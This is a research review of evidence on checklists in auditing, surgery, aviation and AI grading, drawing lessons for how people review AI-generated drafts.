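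### Red flags for fraud

Auditing has the best-known evidence against checklists. Auditors often work through a "red flag" questionnaire, a list of warning signs such as unusually rapid growth or high turnover among senior managers, before judging the risk that a company's accounts are fraudulent. Pincus tested such a questionnaire in 1989. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, it made no significant difference to auditors' risk ratings when the company in the test case was honest, but when the company was fraudulent, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not.

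In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) tested 69 auditors on a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors with a standard risk checklist gave lower risk ratings than those without one. Auditors given a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures, designed less effective plans for uncovering the fraud. The study measured effectiveness against a benchmark that experts had validated.

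Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher were more inclined to consult fraud specialists, but did not plan better procedures themselves. A checklist that lowers the rating could make auditors less likely to ask for help. This is an inference from two separate results, because the researchers assigned the checklists but found only a correlation between higher ratings and the inclination to consult.

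One proposed explanation for these results is that auditors concentrate on the listed signs and neglect others. Pincus thought that auditors without a questionnaire might focus on the bad signs, while those with one considered a more balanced mix of good, neutral and bad signs. That balance can be misleading, because a fraudulent company can look healthy in most respects.

The questionnaire in a later experiment by Wood, which had 19 yes-or-no questions, shows how this might happen. In Wood's high-risk case, one family dominated the board of a textbook publisher, and much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. An auditor might reasonably answer "yes" to four questions and "no" to fifteen. The page would then look mostly reassuring, even though the four "yes" answers are the ones that matter.

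Wood's explanation is that a questionnaire encourages auditors to compare a company with a mental picture of a typical fraud. Any fact that does not fit the picture then seems to count against fraud, even if it is irrelevant. To test this, Wood asked 140 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms to read a case and rate the risk of fraud from 0 to 9. Some read only relevant facts, while others also read six irrelevant ones, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays.

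| Company | Facts in the case | Rating with questionnaire | Rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk | Irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk | Irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

On average across the two companies, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by questionnaire users by 0.63 points and had almost no effect on those given by the others. Wood concludes that the questionnaire impaired judgment. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, since the p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test.

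The table also allows a more favorable reading of the questionnaire. When the high-risk case contained only relevant facts, users rated the risk almost a full point higher than non-users did, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. Adding irrelevant facts brought their ratings back to about the same level as everyone else's. Users also rated the two companies further apart, by an average of 1.55 points against 0.85 for non-users, though that difference could be due to chance. The questionnaire seems to have helped only when the case contained no irrelevant facts, whereas real audits and many AI drafts contain a lot of irrelevant material.

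Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) defend fraud checklists in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, arguing that some of the criticism applies only to generic lists whose users combine the signs of fraud in their heads. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and using a formal rule to combine the answers, which might prevent fifteen unimportant noes from outweighing four serious yeses.

Another remedy is to have auditors explicitly link a client's red flags and unusual figures to what its managers were trying to achieve. In a dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to do this identified more of the relevant fraud risks. The prompt resembles a scenario more than a checklist, because to answer it the auditor must work out how the facts fit together.

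### When a completed list reassures

Checklists have worked better in audit tasks where each item corresponds to something the auditor can find. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites a study by Bierstaker and Thibodeau in which auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. It also cites a study by Bonner, Libby and Nelson in which a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their probability estimates.

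Van Rinsum and colleagues suspected that a checklist could work as intended and still distort a related judgment. They tested this on 55 auditors at a large accounting firm in the Netherlands. The auditors read two cases in which a company used aggressive accounting without clearly breaking any rule, once to lower its profits and once to raise them. They then rated each method's acceptability on an eleven-point scale.

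Half of them first completed a checklist taken from one used in practice. Its items, 14 for one case and 11 for the other, were questions about whether the accounts disclosed certain facts, to be answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The accounts disclosed everything relevant. None of the items had any bearing on whether the accounting method was appropriate.

Auditors who had completed the checklist were more accepting of both methods. Their average ratings were 6.2 and 5.8, compared with 4.2 for each case among auditors without it. Answering the checklist's questions therefore changed how auditors answered a different question. The researchers had made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the experiment can't show that the more lenient auditors were wrong.

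The number of disclosure gaps that auditors recorded was unrelated to their ratings, which suggests that completing the checklist mattered more than what they found with it. An auditor could reasonably think that an aggressive method does less harm when the company discloses it fully, and the checklist may have drawn attention to how full the disclosure was. But if that were why checklist users were more accepting, those who recorded gaps should have been less so. The evidence is not decisive, because fewer than 30 auditors used the checklist.

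Nothing relevant was missing, but the auditors marked an average of 2.15 of the 14 items as not disclosed. Only one item was irrelevant to the case and could have led them to confuse "no" with "not applicable", so on average they wrongly marked at least one item that was disclosed. Experienced professionals can raise false alarms even when a checklist simply asks whether something is present.

The effect was larger among auditors who believed that the company's management had hired them than among those who believed an independent audit committee had. Those who believed management had hired them were the strictest group in the experiment without the checklist and the most lenient with it. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2018) make this their main result in the published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting*. They suggest that the checklist puts auditors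 in a less critical state of mind, which lets a bias towards the client affect their judgments.

### What should carry over to AI drafts

The advantage of specific content over general reminders is the finding most likely to carry over to reviewing AI outputs. "Consider whether the AI could be wrong" gives a reviewer about as little guidance as the instruction to consider alternatives gave the students in Berlin. In the hypothetical hospital summary, the item "Was the patient on dialysis when creatinine fell?" would have given the reviewer the idea they needed.

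However, whoever writes a checklist has to know what to put on it. The common causes of breathlessness are fairly stable, and a few experienced doctors could list most of them, but a language model's errors depend on the tool, the task and the version. A list based on last year's errors could leave reviewers more confident but no more accurate, like the students whose list lacked the right diagnosis.

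It is also unclear how a list of alternatives would affect a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer. The list might make the reviewer less likely to accept a wrong answer by reminding them of other possibilities. It might just as easily make them more likely to accept it, if they find the AI's answer on the list and stop there. Sibbald's participants also had an answer before they used the checklist, but they had reached it themselves by examining the ECG.

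Scenario-based reading should transfer to drafts whose sources the reviewer can consult. A reviewer could look up every drug in the summary in the medication chart and write the two doses side by side, while a colleague checks the chart for drugs the summary omits. The software experiments differed, though, in that many faults in a specification are contradictions within a single document, which a reviewer can find without opening another. The specifications also contained enough faults to make the effort worthwhile, whereas someone reviewing the output of a good AI tool may complete the procedure on dozens of drafts without finding any. The experiments were too short to show whether people would keep following the procedure.

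The fraud results are harder to apply to AI drafts. Fraudsters hide what they have done, so a red flag is only a hint, and the auditor still has to judge what all the hints together indicate. A reviewer of an AI draft has less to weigh, because many of its claims are either in the source or not. But items about the whole draft, such as whether its conclusion is sound, still require weighing evidence. A reviewer who has just confirmed fifteen accurate details may give those details too much weight, as Recchia's freelancers seem to have done.

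The disclosure experiment is probably the most worrying for AI review. A language model can easily produce every section a template requires, so its drafts will usually pass items that check only whether something is present. In a person's draft, a missing section can be a sign of carelessness elsewhere, but reviewers seldom get that warning from AI drafts. If reviewers react as the Dutch auditors did, a checklist of such items could help them catch omissions but also make them more lenient about wrong content.

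The checklist had the most effect on the auditors who had the most reason to please management. Many people who review an AI draft requested it themselves and want to be finished with it. Having them judge the content before they complete the items about missing sections might help, but van Rinsum and colleagues did not test that order.

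## Surgical and cockpit checklists in routine use

Most of the experiments with checklists were too short to show whether people keep making the checks once a list is part of the job, but surgical teams and airline crews have used checklists for years. Researchers in surgery have mostly compared complications and deaths before and after hospitals adopted a list, while researchers in aviation have sat behind pilots and watched them use one.

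### Patients before and after the surgical checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals that were adopting WHO's nineteen-item checklist. The hospitals were in eight countries, four rich and four poorer. Of 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospital adopted the checklist, 11.0% had a major complication and 1.5% died. Of 3,955 patients who had surgery afterwards, 7.0% had a major complication and 0.8% died.

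The researchers also recorded whether each patient received all six safety measures, including antibiotics in the hour before the incision and a sponge count at the end.

| Hospital | All six measures, before | After | Complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 55% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 64% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
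| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% | 92% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 52% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

If the checklist worked by getting teams to take these measures, complications should have fallen most where practice improved most, but the table shows no such pattern. Hospital 1 was already taking nearly all the measures and did not change, yet its complications fell by 40%. The drop at hospital 5 is easier to explain, because although no patient there received all six measures, the share who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Without hospital 5, the overall complication rate would have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

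With only about 500 patients per hospital in each period, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Haynes and colleagues suggest that the briefings and introductions on the list also helped, though they could not measure how often teams held them. They also raise the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them. Results were similar whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but all the staff knew about the project. Besides providing the list, the researchers told each hospital where its practice was weak and helped train its staff, and three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics.

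*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when hospitals across a province adopted checklists. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The study covered more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, drawn from three months before each hospital adopted its checklist and three months after. It left out the three months immediately on either side of the change.

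The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more.

The checklist may still have prevented some deaths. The confidence interval runs from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, which rules out the near-halving in the eight hospitals but not a modest benefit. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations, a worthwhile gain from a list that takes a few minutes.

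Neither study assigned the checklist at random. Haugen and others came closer with a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Five surgical specialties took up the checklist in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance. The trial is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although the staff knew when they were using the checklist.

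The pooled results for surgical checklists are favourable but hard to trust. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. All three linked it to about a quarter fewer deaths and 27% to 44% fewer complications. The most recent, a 2021 analysis by White and others, covered low- and middle-income countries. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low" on a standard scale for judging reviews, partly because of how they combined results and handled unpublished studies. Most of the underlying studies were observational. In the meta-analysis by Abbott and others, chance could not explain nearly 90% of the variation between studies, so the average may not apply well to any particular hospital.

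### Weak studies or weak use

The findings may conflict because the positive studies overstate the checklist's benefit. Hospitals may have been improving anyway, and those that volunteer for a safety project are probably working on safety in other ways too. Urbach and colleagues add that among the thousands of hospitals adopting the checklist, some will see better results by chance, and those are the most likely to publish. Haynes and colleagues had already pointed out that their study took less than a year, which left little time for a general trend to cut complications by a third.

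The other explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the form but not the practice. The province did not require team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the hospitals' self-reported compliance figures in an editorial and thought three months was too short for an effect to appear. His doubt about the figures seems reasonable, but his point about timing is weaker. Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use, and most of their hospitals finished within three months, whereas Urbach's second period did not begin until the fourth month. Critics writing in Longwoods, apparently including two who had co-written the eight-hospital study, also objected to Urbach's method and worried that publishing the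 study would do patients a disservice.

Some evidence links fuller use of checklists to better results. González Mariño reports that in a meta-analysis by Bergs and others, complications fell more where teams complied more fully with the care on the list. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients whose checklist was complete had 77% lower odds of dying than patients treated before the hospital introduced it. Patients with a partly completed checklist did no better than those earlier patients, and patients with no checklist did worse.

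The Dutch figures seem to overstate the benefit, though, because it is hard to believe that filling in the remaining boxes prevents three deaths in four. A team operating on someone who is bleeding to death has less time for the checklist, and the patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the link between completed checklists and survival.

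Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist, since about 61% had day surgery and a fifth of all procedures were eye operations. But this can't fully explain the result, because among patients who stayed in hospital the risk of death fell by about the same proportion as it did overall, from 1.71% to 1.58%, again not significantly. A review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that complications fell in poorer settings but apparently not in developed countries. In several of the studies, deaths fell but complications did not, which is odd if the checklist saves lives by preventing complications.

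The checklist probably does some good when a hospital introduces it with training and close attention, though less than the first study suggested. Simply requiring the form seems to add little. A firm that tells its staff to attach a completed checklist to every AI draft would be more like Ontario than like the eight pilot hospitals.

### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Outcome studies can't show how people use a checklist, so someone has to watch them. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations of 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, studied each airline's manual beforehand and sat behind the crew with a small notepad.

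Any departure from the manual counted as a deviation, even if it was trivial or unintentional. Examples included saying "set" when the list called for a number, and starting a checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, when both pilots should have been looking outside. Berman wrote up each flight afterwards, and the researchers then sorted the deviations by type.

The researchers counted 899 deviations, or 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring, which is the pilots' duty to watch the aircraft and each other, and the other 314 concerned flying and managing the aircraft. About a third of the flights had no checklist deviations, and the most on any one flight was 13.

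The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is small compared with the number of opportunities for error. One airline's checklists had 197 lines, counting challenges and responses separately, so 3.2 deviations would be about 1.6% of the lines. Dismukes and Berman put the error rate well below 1%, because a pilot can get each line wrong in several ways. The table shows what the deviations were and how many somebody caught.

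| Checklist deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Crew used the list as a recipe instead of a check | 48 | 1 |
| Pilot answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Pilot omitted an item, or did it wrongly or in part | 42 | 6 |
| Crew started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Pilot ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Pilot did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |

The most common deviation was to set each control while reading the checklist, instead of setting them all from memory first and then using the list to check them. This removes the second check, and any step that is not on the list may never get done. The procedure sometimes contributed to the deviation. One checklist repeated almost every step the pilot had just finished, and Dismukes and Berman suspect that pilots saw little point in doing everything twice.

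A forgotten checklist is easy to notice because the other pilot is waiting for it, and in 10 of 13 cases the other pilot suggested running it. Nobody corrected any of the 17 cases in which a pilot recited the checklist from memory, which sounds much like reading it. Similarly, an office manager will probably notice a missing form sooner than a carelessly completed one.

Only 18% of all deviations were caught, about 14% by the pilots and the rest by air traffic controllers, Berman and others. Other observers had reported 36% on airline flights, and a simulator study had reported 63%, but Berman recorded many small deviations that those researchers may have ignored. A deviation counted as caught only if somebody corrected or mentioned it, so the figure leaves out any that a pilot noticed and let pass. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, the most common reason pilots gave for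 saying nothing was that the error was too minor to mention, and the next was that they had not noticed it.

Captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations when they were monitoring, while first officers in the same role caught 12%. The first officers may have noticed less or been more reluctant to speak up. A junior employee who checks a partner's AI-assisted memo is in a similar position, and may be a weaker safeguard than people assume when they see two names on the form.

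Very few of the deviations did any harm. The researchers traced the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89% of deviations had no visible effect. Another 44 put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed, and only five of those were checklist deviations. The study relied on one observer, Berman, who recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best and was sometimes too busy writing to watch, so the true number is probably higher.

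### Right answers about wrong settings

In 1988 Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after takeoff from Dallas–Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed. The cockpit voice recorder showed that they had run the checklist, with one officer calling "flaps" and another giving the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". Degani and Wiener report in *Cockpit Checklists* that investigators found the reply came less than a second after the call, hardly long enough to look at a lever, a dial and a light.

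Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for replies like this. A pilot who set the control a minute earlier may answer from memory. Memory is unreliable because a pilot who has set the same switch hundreds of times can confuse this flight with an earlier one, possibly from the same morning. The reply can also become automatic, so that hearing "flaps" is enough to prompt "fifteen".

In "looking without seeing", the pilot looks at the control but misreads its setting. Because the switch has been in the right position on nearly every previous flight, the pilot sees what experience predicts, especially in a quick glance. Dismukes and Berman say that a person needs to look at something for about 0.3 seconds to take it in properly. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed admitted that they had at some time looked at a wrong setting, seen it as right and answered accordingly.

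An observer can't easily tell these apart. Berman judged where pilots were looking by their head position, which would miss a pilot who faced the panel but didn't register what it showed. The 43 cases of answering without looking therefore mix different failures and probably leave some out.

A crew can also miss a wrong setting on more than one check. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation switch set to manual. The crew missed the setting during preflight preparation, the Before Start checklist and the After Takeoff checklist. They then misread the warning horn and lost consciousness as the air thinned. All 121 people on board died. Although the checks were separate, each came after preparation that should have put the switch in its usual position, so the crew had the same reason each time to expect it there.

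Pilots seldom find out that their checking has got worse. Dismukes and Berman point out that skipping a check usually has no consequence, because the item was correct anyway. People who review the output of a good AI tool get similarly misleading feedback. If one draft in thirty has an error, a reviewer who stops opening the sources will miss nothing in the other 29, and may never hear about the error.

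Reliable automation can also weaken a human check. On the observed flights, one pilot had to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before a chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call or made it late about a third of the time, often speaking only after the chime. The pilot had only a few seconds to make the call, but the researchers also suspect that crews had come to rely on the chime. A call that follows the chime does not protect against the chime failing. Similarly, a reviewer who waits for the software to highlight doubtful passages before reading closely is not protected if the software misses one.

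### Interruptions, long lists and the timetable

Degani and Wiener made their flights about two decades earlier. They did not count errors and say they never meant to produce statistics, but they describe habits that the later study also found. At night, some pilots took the card from its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card and left it in place while they recited the list. Pilots who read out the items often looked at the card instead of checking that their colleague's answer was right.

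Interruptions are dangerous because a paper list does not record where the reader stopped. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 quit at 35,000 feet, with plenty of fuel left in the centre tank. The first officer had been running the Climb checklist alone and planned to pause partway through until the captain called for the flaps and slats to be retracted. Immediately after that call, a radio instruction told the crew to change frequency. The first officer handled both and returned to the list, apparently without having switched on the centre tank's pumps. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

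Some checklists make an interruption almost certain. Degani and Wiener quote a report from a crew in Denver who reached the fuel item before the fuel truck had come. They put the item off, finished the list, took off and discovered about ten minutes later that nobody had fuelled the aircraft. According to the report, the fuel was not yet on board when crews reached that item in about three-quarters of the airline's Denver departures. Most crews there therefore had to remember to return to it, although a checklist is supposed to spare them from relying on memory.

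Interruption does not explain every omission. Dismukes and Berman saw many items go missing when nothing had disturbed the crew.

Degani and Wiener found that long checklists encouraged shortcuts. To save time, crews used them as step-by-step instructions, or read out several items together and got the answers back together. Nuclear power plant operators similarly carried out several steps and then ticked them all at once. These findings don't show how many more checks people skip as a list gets longer, a figure required for the earlier model of checking.

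Dismukes and Berman's figures allow a rough test of whether crews deviate more often on longer checklists. Before taxiing, crews had 80 lines to complete, far more than at any other stage, and made about 1.7 deviations per 100 lines. During descent they had only 19 lines but made 2.9 deviations per 100, and while taxiing in after landing they had 22 lines and made 0.5 per 100. Crew workload seems to have mattered more than checklist length. The test is rough because the line counts come from one type of aircraft at one airline, while the deviations come from all 60 flights. It also compares different lists at different stages of a flight, rather than long and short versions of the same list.

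Repeating an item has a similar trade-off. A second check may catch what the first one missed, but Degani and Wiener warn that crews may take an item less seriously if they know it will be checked again. They would repeat only the few items that could cause an accident on their own. They offer no measurements on this point. Some pilots already ran a short list of their own from memory just before takeoff, in case the crew had done the official checklist badly.

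Degani and Wiener also blame production pressure, the airline's push to leave on time. In one incident report, a captain began the takeoff while the flight engineer was still working through the Before Takeoff checklist, although waiting would have taken only about 30 seconds. The engineer finished it when the aircraft was 10 knots below a critical takeoff speed.

Dismukes and Berman found no significant difference in the number of deviations between 15 late flights and 42 that were on time. Fifteen flights may be too few to show a difference, and crews that were on time may have hurried to stay on schedule. US accident investigators had earlier found that 55% of the accident flights in a study of crew error were running late, a much higher share than among ordinary flights. Lateness could contribute to accidents without increasing the number of deviations on ordinary flights, for instance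 if it leaves a crew less time to recover when something else goes wrong.

### How a hospital reaches 100%

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first three months of public reporting and in at least 98% from then on. By early 2013, almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Each hospital's figure is the percentage of operations in which someone in the operating room, often a nurse, decided that the team had completed the list.

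Levy and others observed 142 operations at a children's hospital for a 2012 paper that Urbach and colleagues cite. The hospital's records listed the pre-incision part of the checklist as completed for every operation, but the observers reported that no team had carried out every check in it.

A gap like that can arise even with honest reporting, because the record has one entry per operation and the checklist has nineteen items. If a team makes each check 97% of the time, and misses on different items are independent, it would complete all nineteen in only 56% of operations (0.97^19). The nurse could still truthfully report that the team had used the checklist every time.

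The record also doesn't show whether someone made a check or only said the words. A surgeon can say "antibiotics given" without checking, because somebody always gives them. The Delta crew's record would have shown the flaps item as completed. The person who fills in the form has usually just taken part in the operation, has other work waiting and knows that the hospital will publish the result.

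Even in the eight pilot hospitals, where results were good, 43% of patients missed at least one of the six safety measures after the checklist was introduced. For most patients, the clinical teams supplied the data on these measures themselves, so the true share may have been higher.

Research only partly shows how surgical teams use checklists. *Beyond compliance*, a systematic review of 13 observational studies with about 17,900 participants, distinguishes between using the checklist and completing it. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), another review, notes that studies rarely describe how teams go through the list. When results are disappointing, researchers therefore usually can't tell whether the checks didn't help or the team never made them.

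The equivalent record for AI drafts would be the share with a completed checklist attached. An employer could bring that share close to 100% within weeks by refusing drafts without one, but someone would have to watch the reviewers or redo a sample of their work to find out whether they had made the checks.

### Tired of the list or short of time

Checklist fatigue is a frequent complaint, but few people have measured it. González Mariño cites concerns that surgical checklists add to the workload, that staff see parts of them as one more bureaucratic hurdle, and that ticking boxes can give an illusion of safety. These concerns are plausible, and much of the research behind them is qualitative. That research shows that staff resent checklists, but it doesn't show that they pay less attention to the fiftieth than to the first.

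To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people through many lists and find that their checking got worse while the time available and the difficulty of the work stayed the same. None of the studies described here did this. Dismukes and Berman had hoped to watch more crews twice, but scheduling made that impractical, and they watched only two a second time.

Their data contain a few indirect clues, none of which points clearly to fatigue. Longer flights did not have more deviations. Pilots in their first year in a particular aircraft and seat made about as many as more experienced pilots, although years of using the same lists should have tired the experienced group more. This is weak evidence, because only 20 of 109 observations were of first-year pilots, and those pilots had flown with other checklists before. Crews who made more checklist deviations before takeoff tended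 to make more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). That looks like a difference in habits between crews, although a hard flight or an observer who noticed more could produce the same pattern.

Habit may explain more than weariness does. Dismukes and Berman argue that any simple task becomes fast and automatic with practice, so reading every line of a familiar list starts to feel slow and awkward. This fits the definition of checklist fatigue used here, since attention declines as the list becomes routine, but "fatigue" is a misleading word because this can happen to a pilot who is rested, willing and in no hurry.

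Time pressure is a different problem from inattention. A hurried reviewer skips checks because something else is waiting, and would probably do them if the deadline moved. Extra time does little for a reviewer who has stopped paying attention to the items, because that reviewer can rush through the list even when there is plenty of time. The two problems also make each other worse, since rushed people rely more on automatic answers.

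Time pressure and checklist fatigue would be easier to tell apart in AI review than in a cockpit. The software could record how long each item took and whether the reviewer opened the source, and the employer could occasionally plant a known error in a draft. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors on busy days and more on quiet ones, the cause would probably be time pressure. A steady decline over months, regardless of workload, would look more like checklist fatigue.

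## Tests of checklists filled in by software

Software that records how a reviewer uses a checklist can also keep the reviewer's place, mark which items are still open or fill in the answers. Aircraft makers have built checklists with such features for decades, and AI models can now answer items that need judgment, such as whether a medical note leaves out anything important. As software fills in more of the list, the record has fewer gaps, but it becomes harder to tell what the person confirming the answers has checked.

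### The engine shutdown in the simulator

The best-known evidence against automated checklists comes from a NASA flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (1992). Mosier, Palmer and Degani compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a scenario involving an engine shutdown, and compared working from the checklist with working from memory. They concluded that crews gather less information when they work from memory, or when a checklist encourages them to rely on what it shows about the aircraft's state, and that this may lead to dangerous errors.

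*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots in the study obeyed an automated checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The abstract of the original paper gives neither percentages nor the number of crews.

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) apparently describes another part of the same experiment. Twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short flights. One electronic checklist required crews to acknowledge each item, another marked items complete automatically, and a paper checklist served as the control. If the researchers split the crews evenly, four crews used each checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction,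 about one time in four. The warning is plausible, but it may rest on the behaviour of two crews.

Larger experiments give firmer evidence, though with students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 undergraduates who monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

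Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83 of the 88 events it handled properly, compared with 72 for students without it. But the aid failed to announce six other events, and students with it missed an average of 2.4 of those, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them even though the correct information was on the same screen. The aid improved performance overall because it was usually right, but students using it did worse than unaided students when it failed.

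### What electronic checklists prevent

Boeing designed its electronic checklist to stop pilots from skipping items, losing their place or doing steps out of order. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists fifteen ways a paper checklist can go wrong and credits the Boeing 777's electronic version with preventing or reducing fourteen of them. A box on the screen marks the next incomplete item, and the list does not show as complete until the crew has dealt with every item. For many settings, a sensor reads the position of the switch or lever, and the item turns green only when the position is right.

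An electronic checklist could have prevented a 1987 crash in Detroit that killed 156 people. The crew forgot to set the flaps and skipped the Taxi checklist, the only one that would have reminded them. The first officer then read the next list, Before Takeoff, and a warning system failed to sound. An electronic checklist would have displayed the skipped list, with the flaps item still open, when the first officer asked for the next one.

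Two Boeing employees estimated the benefit of electronic checklists using 81 accidents since 1978, selected because the crew might have made a checklist error. For each accident, they multiplied the probability that the crew had made such an error by the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. The table shows the totals.

| What the electronic checklist does | Estimated accidents prevented |
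|---|---|
| Keeps the crew's place and shows open items | 8.3 |
| Also senses settings and brings up the right emergency list, as on the 777 | 15.2 |
| Also warns the crew if a list is incomplete before takeoff or landing | 19.5 |

More than half of the estimated benefit of the Boeing 777's electronic checklist doesn't depend on sensors. Document review software could easily work the same way, by keeping unanswered items on the screen and not marking the review as finished until they are answered.

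Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts were not impartial and that nobody had tested their estimates experimentally. The method also counts accidents that an electronic checklist might have prevented but leaves out any it might have caused. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, mentions an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Myers also warns that pilots can come to depend on the automation and monitor passively, and quotes FAA advice that crews may still need to call out some items.

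These benefits carry over only partly to a pre-filled checklist for an AI draft. On the 777, a sensor checks that the pilot has moved the lever. With a pre-filled checklist, a person has to check the software, a job at which Skitka's students did badly. A sensor also measures one physical fact. Software can similarly compare a dose in a summary with the dose in the medication chart, but it has nothing to measure for an item such as "summary is complete".

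Some designers have gone further and had the checklist carry out its own steps. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, tested this on 12 airline pilots in a simulator. Half used a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist, and half used a version that set many of the switches itself. The second group finished 31.3% faster after an electrical failure and 42.0% faster after a hydraulic one, with no change in reported workload or in awareness of the situation. (They were also nine years younger on average, which may have helped.)

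Linskens and colleagues did not study automation bias in the experiment, but they limited what the software could do. The pilots still handled irreversible actions and steps that both of them must agree on aloud.

### AI graders with a checklist

An AI model that fills in a checklist has to judge most items, and the list may not make it a better judge. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, using GPT-4o to write yes-or-no checklists in six ways. In one task, the models picked the better of two responses to a request, and in the other they scored single responses from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well the models' verdicts agreed with those of human raters.

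One study had each model judge every case ten times, then compared using a checklist for every case, for none, and only for cases where the ten verdicts disagreed. Selective use made a statistically significant difference, often for the better, in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when models picked between two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored single responses. No way of writing the checklist was best for every model.

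The scoring task may have left little room for improvement. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another (correlations of 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones), so even a perfect grader could not have matched them closely.

To find out which items mattered, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time for the smallest model. About 60% of the helpful items they examined restated a key requirement of the request, such as the length of a letter, and about 30% covered something important that the request didn't state. In checklists that worsened agreement with people, about 40% of the items were harmful, each only slightly.

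The researchers judged more than 85% of the harmful items they read to be usable, and most of these resembled items that people had written for the same requests. They suspect that problems with the human scores partly explain this result. Either way, someone who approves an AI-written checklist by reading it through would probably miss the items that make the grading worse.

All eight models are old now, and agreeing with people about quality is different from finding errors. Selective use is still an appealing idea for review. An employer could run an AI checker several times and send a person the items on which its answers differ, although this would miss any mistake that the checker makes every time.

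### One hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, directly measured how well AI systems find errors by planting ten in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, drawn partly from existing checklists for judging research. The first set was too easy for the AI systems, so Litvak made later sets harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

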